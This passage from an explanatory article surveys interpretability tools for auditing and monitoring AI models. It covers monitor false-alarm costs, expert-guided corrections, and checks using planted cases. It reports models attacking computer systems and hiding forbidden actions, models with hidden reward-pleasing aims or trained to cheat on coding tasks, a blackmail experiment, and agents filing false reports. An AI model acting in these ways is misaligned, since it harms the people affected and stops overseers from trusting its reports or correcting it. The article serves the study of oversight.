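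Lindsey gives two practical reasons. The first is that developers have relied on reading what models write while they reason, but newer models do more of their reasoning silently. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies increasingly have to explain to the public what happened and why.

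A few people can spend weeks investigating a single incident, but a monitor has to check everything. If it examined a million conversations a day and raised a false alarm on one in a thousand, people would have 1,000 harmless conversations to review. At five minutes each, that is 83 hours a day, or full-time work for about ten people. A small change in the false alarm rate can therefore make human review practical or impractical.

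### Who should be asking the questions?

Most of these tools are designed for people who understand neural networks. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, by Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, proposes a system for experts in other fields. For example, a family doctor who disagrees with a model's diagnosis could ask for the reason. The system might answer that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. If the doctor knows that the link doesn't hold for a group the patient belongs to, the doctor could say so in ordinary language.

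An agent would then turn the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model, find the components responsible, compare several ways of changing them and make a permanent correction. It would also check for side effects, since the model should still consider iron deficiency in other patients. Unlike activation oracles, which only read a model, this system would change it. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps the expert catch mistakes, and would count it as a failure if it persuades the expert to accept a wrong answer.

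The paper is a research plan, and one of its examples shows how a correction could go wrong. A patient has a cough and feels short of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the system reports that the model paid too little attention to jet lag, which the paper treats as the more reasonable explanation. But long flights raise the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, which can cause both symptoms and can kill. Permanently changing the model to favour jet lag could therefore harm later patients. Someone would have to review the experts' corrections as carefully as the model's answers.

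*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people question the model under study directly. In agentic interpretability, the model explains itself over a long conversation and adapts to what the person seems to understand, as a tutor would. Interpretability agents, despite the similar name, are systems that run experiments on another network. The main hope for agentic interpretability is that people can learn concepts that models have discovered and humans haven't.

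Nanda and his coauthors accept that this method gives up completeness for interaction, and that it is less suitable for high-stakes cases in which a model might be deceptive. A deceptive model can't be trusted to report its own deception. The method is also hard to evaluate because each person's replies shape the conversation, so a model may explain an idea well to one person and badly to another.

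At the other extreme, some people would automate all of the work. In late November 2026, tsogt argued in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that it is time to do so because weaker models can interpret stronger ones. If that is right, a developer could use an older, well-tested model to inspect a new one it doesn't yet trust. Cammarata also wants experiments "at agentic scale", but to support the direct study of neurons and circuits.

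The argument about weaker models relies on different models representing the world in similar ways, and as noted earlier, the evidence for that is limited. The best argument for full automation is probably that people can't read millions of explanations, whatever form they take. That is a reason to have machines produce the explanations, but it leaves open how anyone would know that the explanations were true.

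### Explanations that people can't check

The main objection to most of these arrangements is that a person who reads only a summary can't tell whether it is accurate, and fluent language makes this easy to forget. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes this point about natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. A reader can't trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the model that writes the text may invent the thoughts the reader is trying to monitor.

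One reply is to check a random sample by hand, starting from the original evidence. By the sampling arithmetic given earlier, even if 100 explanations all pass, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. For circuits that take two hours each, checking that many would take 200 hours. The checker should also write an explanation before seeing the machine's, since it is easy to see a pattern in the evidence once someone has described it.

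Researchers can also test a tool on models whose flaws they know. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports two such tests of the Jacobian lens. One used the model with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, which people and agents had audited earlier. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's top 25 words even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, or when the researchers used the logit lens on the flawed model. But the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know might have missed them in a list made up mostly of words like "assistant" and "chat".

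The other test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it was about to answer an ordinary request for code, the lens showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which almost never appeared for the comparison model. These words were already common after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The researchers interpret them as signs of deceptive intent, but they could also reflect the subject of those documents, and the lens alone can't distinguish the two.

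A team can check a filter while it is in use by secretly adding known cases to the material it examines. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 planted examples of misbehaviour, the team can be fairly confident that the monitor catches between about 78 and 97 per cent of similar cases. The estimate doesn't cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

Causal tests check whether the model behaves as an explanation predicts, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance. The blackmail experiment was one such test. In another, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They predicted that this would also improve its behaviour when nobody interrupted, and it did. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing the directions for these words undid most of the improvement.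 This is strong evidence that the words described something the model was using.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise checked what their autoencoders wrote about Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the prompts and using other interpretability methods. These checks are practical for a few important findings, but a single paragraph of explanation may contain five claims, and each one needs its own experiment. An agent can run those experiments too, but someone has to read its code, given the false reports that Tan's group caught.
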